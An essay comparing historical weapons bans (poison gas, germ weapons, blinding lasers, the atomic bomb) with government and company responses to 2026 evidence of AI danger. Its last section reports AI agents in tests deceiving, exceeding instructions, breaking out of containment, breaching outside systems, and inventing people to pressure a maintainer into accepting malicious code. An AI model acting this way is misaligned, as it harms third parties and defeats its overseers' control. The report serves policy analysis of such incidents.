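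This makes the test ban weaker evidence about non-use than it first appears. The protesters had restrained governments from scattering fallout in peacetime, which is different from restraining them in a war. The attitudes the protests left behind connect the two. When Eisenhower complained in 1958 about the power of world opinion, he was talking about people who now saw every nuclear weapon as a source of poison, including the small ones his government had hoped to use.

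### Whether people had to be harmed

Public reaction bore little relation to the number of dead. Most Americans approved of the 1945 bombings, which killed at least 110,000 people, while the 1954 Castle Bravo test, which killed one fisherman within the year, helped start a worldwide movement against nuclear testing. The victims in 1945 belonged to an enemy nation in a war, whereas those in 1954 were fishermen and islanders in peacetime, and anyone who drank milk could imagine being harmed by fallout too.

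Hardly any of the protesters had been harmed themselves, so people can respond without suffering direct harm. They could not see or feel strontium-90, and relied on scientists who had measured it and said that it would cause cancers years later. This forecast moved people when it was about their own children.

Yet forecasts had been available earlier. Warren had described a deserted Manhattan soon after the underwater test, and Bradley had told thousands of readers about radioactive ships. The new facts in 1954 were the sick fishermen in a Japanese hospital and the fallout that had reached other continents. They came together, so nobody can say which mattered more. Strontium had been in the milk for months before Castle Bravo without causing much protest, which suggests that the fishermen were important. But the hydrogen bomb had also just made the whole subject more frightening.

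People sometimes protested without new victims to prompt them. During the Korean War, more than three years before Castle Bravo, American intelligence reported "widespread popular alarm" in Britain at the idea of using the atomic bomb, according to History News Network's *What Has Prevented Nuclear War?* In the early 1980s, almost twenty years after the superpowers had moved their tests underground, Ronald Reagan's talk of fighting and winning a nuclear war set off another worldwide movement. By April 1982 he was saying that nobody could win such a war. These protesters feared a future war, but they also knew what had happened to Hiroshima, so their protests do not prove that people would have felt the same without it.

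If a demonstration had replaced the bombings, the arms race would probably still have led to hydrogen bombs, and their designers could have made the same mistake about lithium that was made at Castle Bravo. A similar accident would then have shown the public the first victims of a nuclear explosion, and might have shocked people more than Castle Bravo did in 1954. A demonstration would therefore have needed to restrain governments only until about 1954, rather than cause all the fear and disgust of the next eighty years. But officials in Washington were already debating an atomic attack on China in November 1950.

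## Weapons restrained with and without a disaster

Nobody can observe how the years between 1945 and 1954 would have gone without Hiroshima, but governments have also held back from using other weapons. They restricted some after many people had died, and others before the weapons had hurt anyone. If restraint always required mass casualties, every rule made before a disaster would have failed.

### Two bans on poison gas

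In 1899 delegates at a peace conference in The Hague agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gases. No army had such a shell. Richard Price, a political scientist who has written a history of the chemical weapons taboo, argues in *The World's Red Line* (2013) that this was a large part of why they agreed. He thinks the delegates wanted something to show for a grand conference and found it easy to ban a weapon that nobody had and few thought important.

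The ban failed in the First World War, its first major test. On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine at Ypres, in Belgium. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) calls this a clear violation, although the declaration had named shells and the gas came from cylinders. Britain, France, Russia, Italy, Austria-Hungary and the United States all used gas later in the war.

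The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas and germs in war. Price thinks people's experience of gas explains less of the ban than it might seem to. Soldiers disagreed about whether gas was worse than other weapons, and in 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, declared it one of the most humane. Artillery had killed far more men but was not banned.

In Price's account, gas was different because a rule against it already existed. Price and Tannenwald describe in *Norms and Deterrence* how the old rule led to the new one. After the war, chemical companies and gas-warfare departments in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas, the companies to win tariffs and the departments to survive. This frightened the public into wanting a ban. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, a committee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon and banning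 its use only against cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead proposed a complete ban on using gas first. The other delegates accepted, partly because they thought they were repeating an old promise and partly because they could still prepare for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. Price and Tannenwald think agreement would have been unlikely without the declaration of 1899.

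This explains well why the ban covered all gas, even when used against soldiers, although the experts had wanted a narrower rule. It is a less convincing reason to discount the casualties. The scare stories of the 1920s were believable because armies had just spent three years gassing each other, and Hughes and the other delegates had lived through it.

Price also points out that gas reached few civilians during the war. He thinks this made them more afraid of it, because they never got used to it as they did to ordinary bombing. Civilians who dreaded gas in the 1930s were mostly imagining an attack that people like them had never experienced. A demonstration of the atomic bomb would have needed to produce the same kind of fear without any injured soldiers to help people imagine an attack.

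### Whether gas was too weak to be worth using

Conant told the Senate in 1945 that armies had held gas back because it was ineffective, a rival explanation to Price's. He also said that fear of retaliation would not stop countries from attacking with the atomic bomb, according to The Harvard Crimson.

Some officers at the time disagreed with him about gas. Alden Waitt, an American general quoted by Price, called it "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses" on the Pacific islands. Germany had developed nerve gases, which were much deadlier than chlorine or mustard gas. According to Meselson in *Controlling Biological and Chemical Weapons*, a single large bomber spreading one of the more toxic nerve gases in the right weather could kill most unprotected people in an area the size of the high-casualty zone at Hiroshima.

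But Conant had a point. Price and Tannenwald concede that gas was easier to defend against than any other recent offensive weapon, and it also depended on the wind. Armies in the Second World War were poorly prepared to use it, which Price and Tannenwald attribute partly to law and public opinion having kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. The two explanations are hard to separate, because an army that doubts a weapon will not train with it and will then find it ineffective.

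Most historians of the subject attribute restraint in the use of gas to a combination of poor preparation, public revulsion and fear of retaliation. The violations suggest that fear of retaliation mattered a good deal. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935, and Japan used chemical weapons in China more than 2,000 times, both against opponents who could not reply in kind. However, this fear does not explain why armies refrained from using lethal gas in Korea, Algeria and Vietnam. Price and Tannenwald say the Americans had no reason to fear a gas attack from Japan either.

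Conant's explanation was therefore too simple, but he was right that usefulness mattered. Gas had uses, and the major powers could fight without it. Price admits that luck helped too. Roosevelt detested gas, but Truman apparently did not, and Price wonders whether the Americans would have used it if the island fighting had gone on for another year or two. If so, the rule against gas might have been broken despite the casualties of the First World War, and by Truman, who later refused to treat the atomic bomb as an ordinary weapon.

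### Germ warfare and the deaths few people knew about

The Geneva Protocol banned germ warfare before anyone had waged it on a large scale in modern times. In the First World War Germany had tried to infect its enemies' horses with anthrax and glanders, apparently without success.

In one case, the early ban encouraged work on the weapons it prohibited. Shiro Ishii, a Japanese army doctor, read his own delegation's report on the protocol and reasoned that governments would not have outlawed germ weapons unless the weapons had great potential. He persuaded the army to let him develop them, and it later built him a large research centre near Harbin, in occupied Manchuria, for what became known as Unit 731. According to Grunden and Tuovinen, about 3,000 prisoners are believed to have died there. Japanese germ attacks, mainly in China, killed or sickened an estimated tens of thousands to hundreds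 of thousands of people, most of them civilians.

A disaster had already happened when governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but it probably did little to bring the treaty about. The United States had given Ishii and his colleagues immunity in return for their data. The Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese captives in December 1949 and published the record in several languages, including English. *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities* (Yang and Wang, 2026) finds that scholars in China, Europe and the United States paid little attention to Unit 731 before the 1980s. Western readers had some reason to distrust the Soviet account. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that in 1949 Moscow began falsely accusing the United States of using germ weapons.

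The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* states that nobody violated the Geneva Protocol's ban on germ warfare. That is at most technically true, because Japan, which used germ weapons in China, did not ratify the protocol until 1970.

Some American officials knew what Shiro Ishii had done, but the public had no equivalent of Hersey's article or the Hiroshima survivors' testimony. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is therefore close to a rule made without a public disaster. However, everyone already knew what it was like to be ill, and most people feared epidemics. A rule against the atomic bomb would not have had that advantage after a bloodless demonstration.

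President Nixon renounced germ weapons on 25 November 1969, just as the American programme had "finally reached fruition after 25 years", according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. But the United States could do without them, because germs may take days or weeks to act, the heat and shock of an exploding shell can kill them, and the country had nuclear weapons if it wanted to threaten mass destruction.

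Of these cases, Nixon's decision comes closest to the offer that the Franck committee wanted the United States to make. A leading military power publicly renounced a weapon and destroyed its stocks, and its ally Britain proposed a treaty under which everyone else would do the same. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, but a few months earlier, at the end of 1971, its leaders had secretly approved a massive expansion of their own germ programme.

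The British draft had included on-site inspection, but American and Soviet negotiators took it out. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities and a large test site, and could have started making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order. The Americans and British confronted Moscow only in 1990, after the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but in 2014 three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

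Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the programme's expansion partly to the threats Soviet leaders thought they faced. Biologists also saw a chance to bring genetic engineering into their backward field by promising the military new weapons. Even after Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Russians that a secret American programme was continuing. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that this deception did not affect the decision to expand.

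The episode counts against the Franck committee's hope that an American renunciation would create trust, but it supports the committee's warning that a promise without inspection would be worthless. Countries have refrained from using germ weapons more consistently than they have obeyed the ban on possessing them. No country is known to have used them on a large scale in war since 1945. Grunden and Tuovinen attribute this only partly to the treaties, and think deterrence and the difficulty of using the weapons may explain much of the rest.

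### Lasers that blind

Lasers designed to blind people are the clearest case of a rule made without a disaster. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal. Louise Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes four meetings of experts that the ICRC held between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied the damage lasers do to the eye and how people cope with sudden blindness, partly to answer the argument that it is better to be blind than dead. Even then, many governments did not want to negotiate about a danger that nobody had proved was urgent.

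In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?* Its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, because the campaigners had almost no laser victims to show. If the atomic bomb had only been demonstrated in 1945, its opponents could similarly have used photographs of Hamburg or Tokyo after the fire raids, though these would have shown burns and not radiation sickness.

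Governments became more interested in blinding lasers when the weapons were about to go on sale. In spring 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a portable laser at an arms fair, claiming in a leaflet that it could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. A rifle-mounted American laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away was due to go into production the same year. Doswald-Beck writes that this news seemed discouraging at first but ended the indifference of many ministries. Evidence that the weapons existed persuaded officials who had been unmoved by medical forecasts.

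The United States was the only country to oppose a new protocol on blinding laser weapons outright at the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995. Human Rights Watch then published details of American laser weapons, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defence, William Perry. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996) shows how suddenly American policy changed. On 31 August the military ordered 50 rifle lasers and 25 low-power training versions for $16.8 million. The next day Perry's department announced that it would prohibit lasers designed to blind people permanently. On 5 October it cancelled the rifle laser, and on 13 October the conference in Vienna adopted the ban.

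The Americans did not lose much. They had spent, by one estimate, more than $400 million on laser weapons without bringing any system fully into service. They also had reason to fear other countries' lasers, since their own troops looked at the enemy through binoculars, which concentrate the beam.

The ban they accepted was narrow. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, although these lasers can also blind people. Within weeks a US Army lawyer suggested that the protocol banned only mass blinding, not the blinding of individual soldiers. Perry later rejected that interpretation.

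ICRC president Cornelio Sommaruga had urged governments to ban blinding laser weapons "before the disaster begins", as Inter Press Service reported, and they largely did. Lasers injured the eyes of at least two Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, and there were unconfirmed reports of laser weapons in other wars. When the protocol came into force in 1998, the ICRC said that no weapon had been outlawed before reaching the battlefield since exploding bullets in 1868, according to the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). However, the gas shells banned in 1899 also seem to have been outlawed before reaching the battlefield.

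The protocol still came about partly because of harm done by another weapon. Governments had called the Vienna conference because landmines were maiming so many people, and Sweden had to press hard to have lasers considered as well.

### The trouble with choosing successful bans

| Rule | Harm before the rule | Who gave something up | How useful the weapon was | Could others check compliance? | How the rule held |
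|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | None | Nobody | Unknown | Use was hard to hide | Failed in 1915 |
| Gas, 1925 | Large-scale use in the First World War | Few; armies could keep stocks | Disputed, but real in some battles | Use, usually; stocks, no | Mostly held in the Second World War, but not in Ethiopia or China; Iraq and Syria used gas later |
| Germ weapons, 1972 | Many deaths in China, little known elsewhere | The United States and Britain, before the treaty | Potentially very deadly, but slow and unreliable | No | The Soviet Union cheated on possession; no known large-scale use in war |
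| Blinding lasers, 1995 | A few eye injuries | The United States cancelled a weapon | Modest | Poorly, because ordinary military lasers can also blind | No known large-scale use |

The laser protocol refutes the claim that governments never restrict a weapon until it has caused a disaster. It leaves open the narrower claim that they need a disaster before they will give up a weapon they badly want. None of these cases tests that claim well, because governments had little desire for the weapons involved, which made them easy to ban.

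The Vienna conference's main task was to tighten the rules on landmines, but it completed only the laser protocol, as the research institute SIPRI notes. Armies relied on landmines, even though these had hurt far more people than lasers had. Most countries agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

The Hague conference of 1899 offers a similar comparison. The delegates banned gas shells and agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. When the balloon ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft looked much more promising, and Germany and France were among the powers that declined to sign.

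Suppose governments consider banning 20 untried weapons, ten that armies want and ten that they do not. They ban one of the wanted weapons and eight of the unwanted ones. Someone who studied only the nine bans would find that none had needed a disaster, and might expect the next untried weapon to be easy to ban. But if armies wanted that weapon, the chance of a ban would be only one in ten.

### What the atomic bomb most resembles

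Of these weapons, gas is the most like the atomic bomb. Great powers produced both in quantity, kept them ready and argued about when they would be worth using. Laser weapons were a minor program that the Pentagon could cancel in five weeks. Germ weapons resemble the bomb in how many people they might kill, but no army had won a victory with them that its generals wanted to repeat.

A demonstration followed by an American offer to renounce the bomb would have set it apart from other weapons before it had killed anyone, much as the Hague declaration did for gas. But unlike the Hague delegates, who gave up nothing, the Americans would have been giving up a working weapon that nobody else had. The history of gas also suggests that the first army to expect a large advantage might have broken the rule, as Germany did in 1915. With the atomic bomb, this could have happened in Korea. Governments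 might then have returned to the rule, as they did with gas in 1925, but only after the deaths that a demonstration was supposed to make unnecessary.

This comparison is imperfect because the bomb was much more powerful than the gases of 1915 and no mask could protect soldiers from it. A country that alone had the bomb would therefore have been more tempted to use it, though the fear of retaliation would also have been stronger once its enemies had it too. If Japan had surrendered within days of a demonstration, the bomb would also have looked like a weapon that could win wars merely by threat. The closest precedent would then be aerial bombing, which governments had tried to restrict when it was done from balloons, but which no rule was restraining by 1945.

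## Evidence of AI danger without mass harm, and what followed it

The people who build artificial intelligence (AI) are now warning governments about it before any disaster, much as the Chicago scientists tried to warn Stimson. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported on a leaked document in which Anthropic, a leading AI company, told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The document also laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

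No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. The evidence of danger consists of laboratory tests, accidents that did little or no harm, and discoveries that companies announced without explaining. Most of it concerns agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools and sometimes the internet. Companies and governments responded many times in 2026, but their responses were rarely binding.

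### What companies found by testing their models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and its rival OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models, partly to look for misalignment. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) explained misalignment as a model not doing what its builders want. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse in simulated attempts at misuse. Both companies published their findings on their blogs. They had already released the models before the tests, which harmed nobody and did not require anyone to act.

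A year later, test results led OpenAI to cancel a release. On 28 September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not launch its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that people had expected it to be much better at working without human help. Such independence would have given users fewer chances to notice either fault.

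OpenAI cited the test results as its reason for shelving a model it had planned to launch in October, so a harmless test evidently can make a company hold back. But real accidents had also put the company under pressure. Its models had broken into another company's systems in July. The day after the announcement, according to Basu, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the first break-ins. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was delaying a share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI shelved this particular model because of the tests, but the accidents may have made it stricter about what counted as a pass.

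Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company had apparently made it alone. OpenAI's competitors could ignore it, and OpenAI itself soon released another model. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

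### The model Anthropic would not sell

Anthropic had held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, nearly six months earlier because it was too good at hacking. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026, and had shown that it could find and exploit software flaws without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, also examined it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports further progress on exercises that involve retrieving a protected piece of data, and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

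Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations, rather than selling it to everyone, so that they could repair their software first. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Outsiders could not easily settle the question because few had the model.

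OpenAI took a similar precaution in September. It said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's strongest capabilities in that area, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Two competitors had now chosen to restrict a release within five months, but neither had promised to do so again.

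Governments began to respond publicly in June. Agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that dangerous AI-powered cyberattacks were months away, not years. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* notes that the agencies named no company, although people in the industry were mostly discussing two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

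The American government went further that month. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would let officials examine their best models up to 30 days before release, and said the government did not intend to license them. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. An October article in Lawfare concluded that the administration now had a "de facto" licensing system.

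The withdrawal lasted 19 days and, unlike nearly everything that followed it, was binding. Its cause is less clear. Officials had an obvious reason to use export controls to keep a model that can break into software from foreign rivals. But the order came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use and two months after it announced Mythos Preview, so they were probably reacting to the new product rather than to the April warning. They were also on bad terms with the company. Basu calls its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "bogeyman" of Trump's movement, and dislike of Anthropic may have made the decision easier.

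### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. To find the limit of what the models could do, it left the internet connection open and switched off the companies' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs an agent acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

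In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided through human vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

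The test was partly to blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But agents also went beyond their limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. The institute could not tell when the agent's reasoning showed that it understood its targets were real.

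AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model, in its written reasoning, often treated the targets as part of the exercise, for reasons that did not hold up. But it also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

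These results weaken the common objection that models misbehave in staged experiments only because they recognise that the scenario is fictional. The replays were also simulations, so they do not fully answer the objection. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the scene as simulated. The July incident supports their advice because the software maintainer was a real person.

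Other tests had gone wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and that OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in exercises built by one outside partner, which had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic scanned its records for more incidents, had a model review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, and found none as serious. Meta reported that a testing error had put one of its models online, and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company.

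Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were grouping different failures together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs by accident, and AISI had done so deliberately. In each case, he said, nobody was monitoring the agents. On his reading, the incidents are evidence of careless testing as much as of dangerous models, and a government could reasonably respond by regulating laboratories' security rather than the models.

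After the incident, AISI began building monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and it now requires staff to justify each grant of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests. These changes apply only to AISI, and there is little doubt about their cause because AISI named the incident as the reason for them.

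In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The headline indicates that his government was planning new restrictions by November.

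The Medicare breach is one of the few cases in which a government connected a specific accident with a plan for new rules. The government may have responded more to the three months of silence than to the damage, since the delay gave it a complaint about secrecy as well as safety. During those months only the company knew of the breach, so it could not have served as a warning to anyone else.

### What politicians did about it

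Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that on 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published a letter saying that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. They asked hospitals, water plants and others to strengthen their defences. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the recent breaches had led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI itself. Those leaders already wanted curbs, so the breaches may have strengthened their argument without changing anyone's mind.

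In September several American senators tried to pass AI legislation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill during what *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) called a panic. But *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation.

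Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, failed to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that senators would even introduce a joint bill before the November election. A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner, though the Senate passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax office, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

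These failures show that two months of alarming disclosures were not enough to overcome a hostile president and a crowded calendar. The evidence may still have moved senators. One objection can stop a bill that most of the chamber supports, and the draft's provisions against state laws gave some senators a reason to oppose it that had nothing to do with the danger.

President Trump preferred a promise, and on 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. He called the accord "morally binding". The one-page text provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start", while the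 president's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Basu reads the accord as Washington's response to the worst run of AI safety failures so far, and its terms partly support him. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to independent audits and to protections against unintended access to other people's systems. Audits are standard in such pacts, but unintended access was exactly what had gone wrong that summer. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee safety.

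The British government had found the most striking of these incidents itself, but Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described ministers struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. A few days later, the government announced plans to change legislation and set up a new system for responding to incidents, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

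On 18 November Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British rules. The missing measures include mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous systems and a legal right for officials to examine models. AISI has been able to test models because companies chose to let it. The committee wrote that agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, and that this had damaged public trust. But the committee can only advise, and the government can reject its recommendations.

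### A discovery announced without the method

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

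Anthropic had been more open in July. Its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find an attack that greatly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The company described both in detail because neither affected any system in use. In December it was dealing with encryption that people rely on, and a full demonstration would have helped criminals start attacking it.

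So the companies showed their evidence to the American government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), citing private disclosures from AI companies, called for the move to the new standards to be sped up immediately. Eight technology firms backed the call. British officials briefed by the Americans confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to make their own switch in several years' time, but moved it up to the first half of 2027.

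No other government response of 2026 followed so directly from a demonstration that hurt nobody, and officials said openly what had prompted them. Acting was also easy because the replacement standards already existed, and adopting them took money and effort but required nobody to give up a capability. The companies did tighten security and safeguards around their models. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

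The public part of the disclosure went less well. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat. On Monday, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on standards built for the quantum era, but independent cryptographers called the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA issued its urgent call and also joined two other government offices in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security companies rose. By Saturday, an American official was assuring people they did not need to hoard food.

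Secrecy probably caused some of this confusion. People who cannot inspect a finding have to judge it by the behaviour of those who can, and the officials seemed to be hurrying while also reassuring the public. The British confirmation helped, because a second government had less reason to exaggerate the American companies' achievements, but anyone who distrusted both governments had no other way to check.

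### Calls for a slower pace

Other people asked for limits on the development of AI as a whole. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AISI noticed its incident the same day and disclosed it a week later, so it cannot have prompted the letter. Many signers knew more about unreleased models than the public did and may have been reacting to what they saw at work.

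Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. The law would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules an industry designs for its own benefit.

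On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go beyond each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The chief executives asking for restraint were still releasing stronger models. They could reply that a company that stops alone loses its place to a rival, but that is a reason to pass a law rather than rely on voluntary promises.

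Six countries, among them France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, as Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, but his appeal is not binding.

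At the beginning of December, companies in the United States were still deciding for themselves whether an alignment test should stop a release, and had promised audits that no statute required. In Britain, examining a model required its maker's consent. In June the American government had forced a company to withdraw a model, but it had used a law written for exports.

### How much the evidence can be credited with

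| What people were shown | Who saw it | Harm | What followed | Whom it bound | Evidence that one caused the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models, 2025 | The public, on company blogs | None | Publication | Nobody | No clear effect to explain |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability, April 2026 | Selected organisations and AISI | None reported | Restricted release; US measures in June | Anthropic, for 19 days | Strong for the release, weak for the June measures |
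| Breach of the Medicare portal, June 2026 | The Australian government, in September | Minor | Plans for restrictions | Nobody yet | Fairly strong |
| Attacks during AISI's tests, July 2026 | The public, a week later | None found | New testing rules; a committee's recommendations | AISI, by its own choice | Strong for the testing rules, moderate for the committee |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's alignment tests, September 2026 | OpenAI | None | OpenAI shelved the model | OpenAI, by its own choice | Strong |
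| Weaknesses in encryption, December 2026 | The US government, then the public in outline | No attack reported; cryptocurrency prices fell | Faster move to new standards | The two companies, by their own choice | Strong |

Evidence of danger without mass harm mostly changed the behaviour of people who had seen it in detail and could act without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI read its own test results, AISI read its own logs, and the NSA received the companies' private disclosures. Senators mostly relied on published accounts, and they needed one another's agreement to act.

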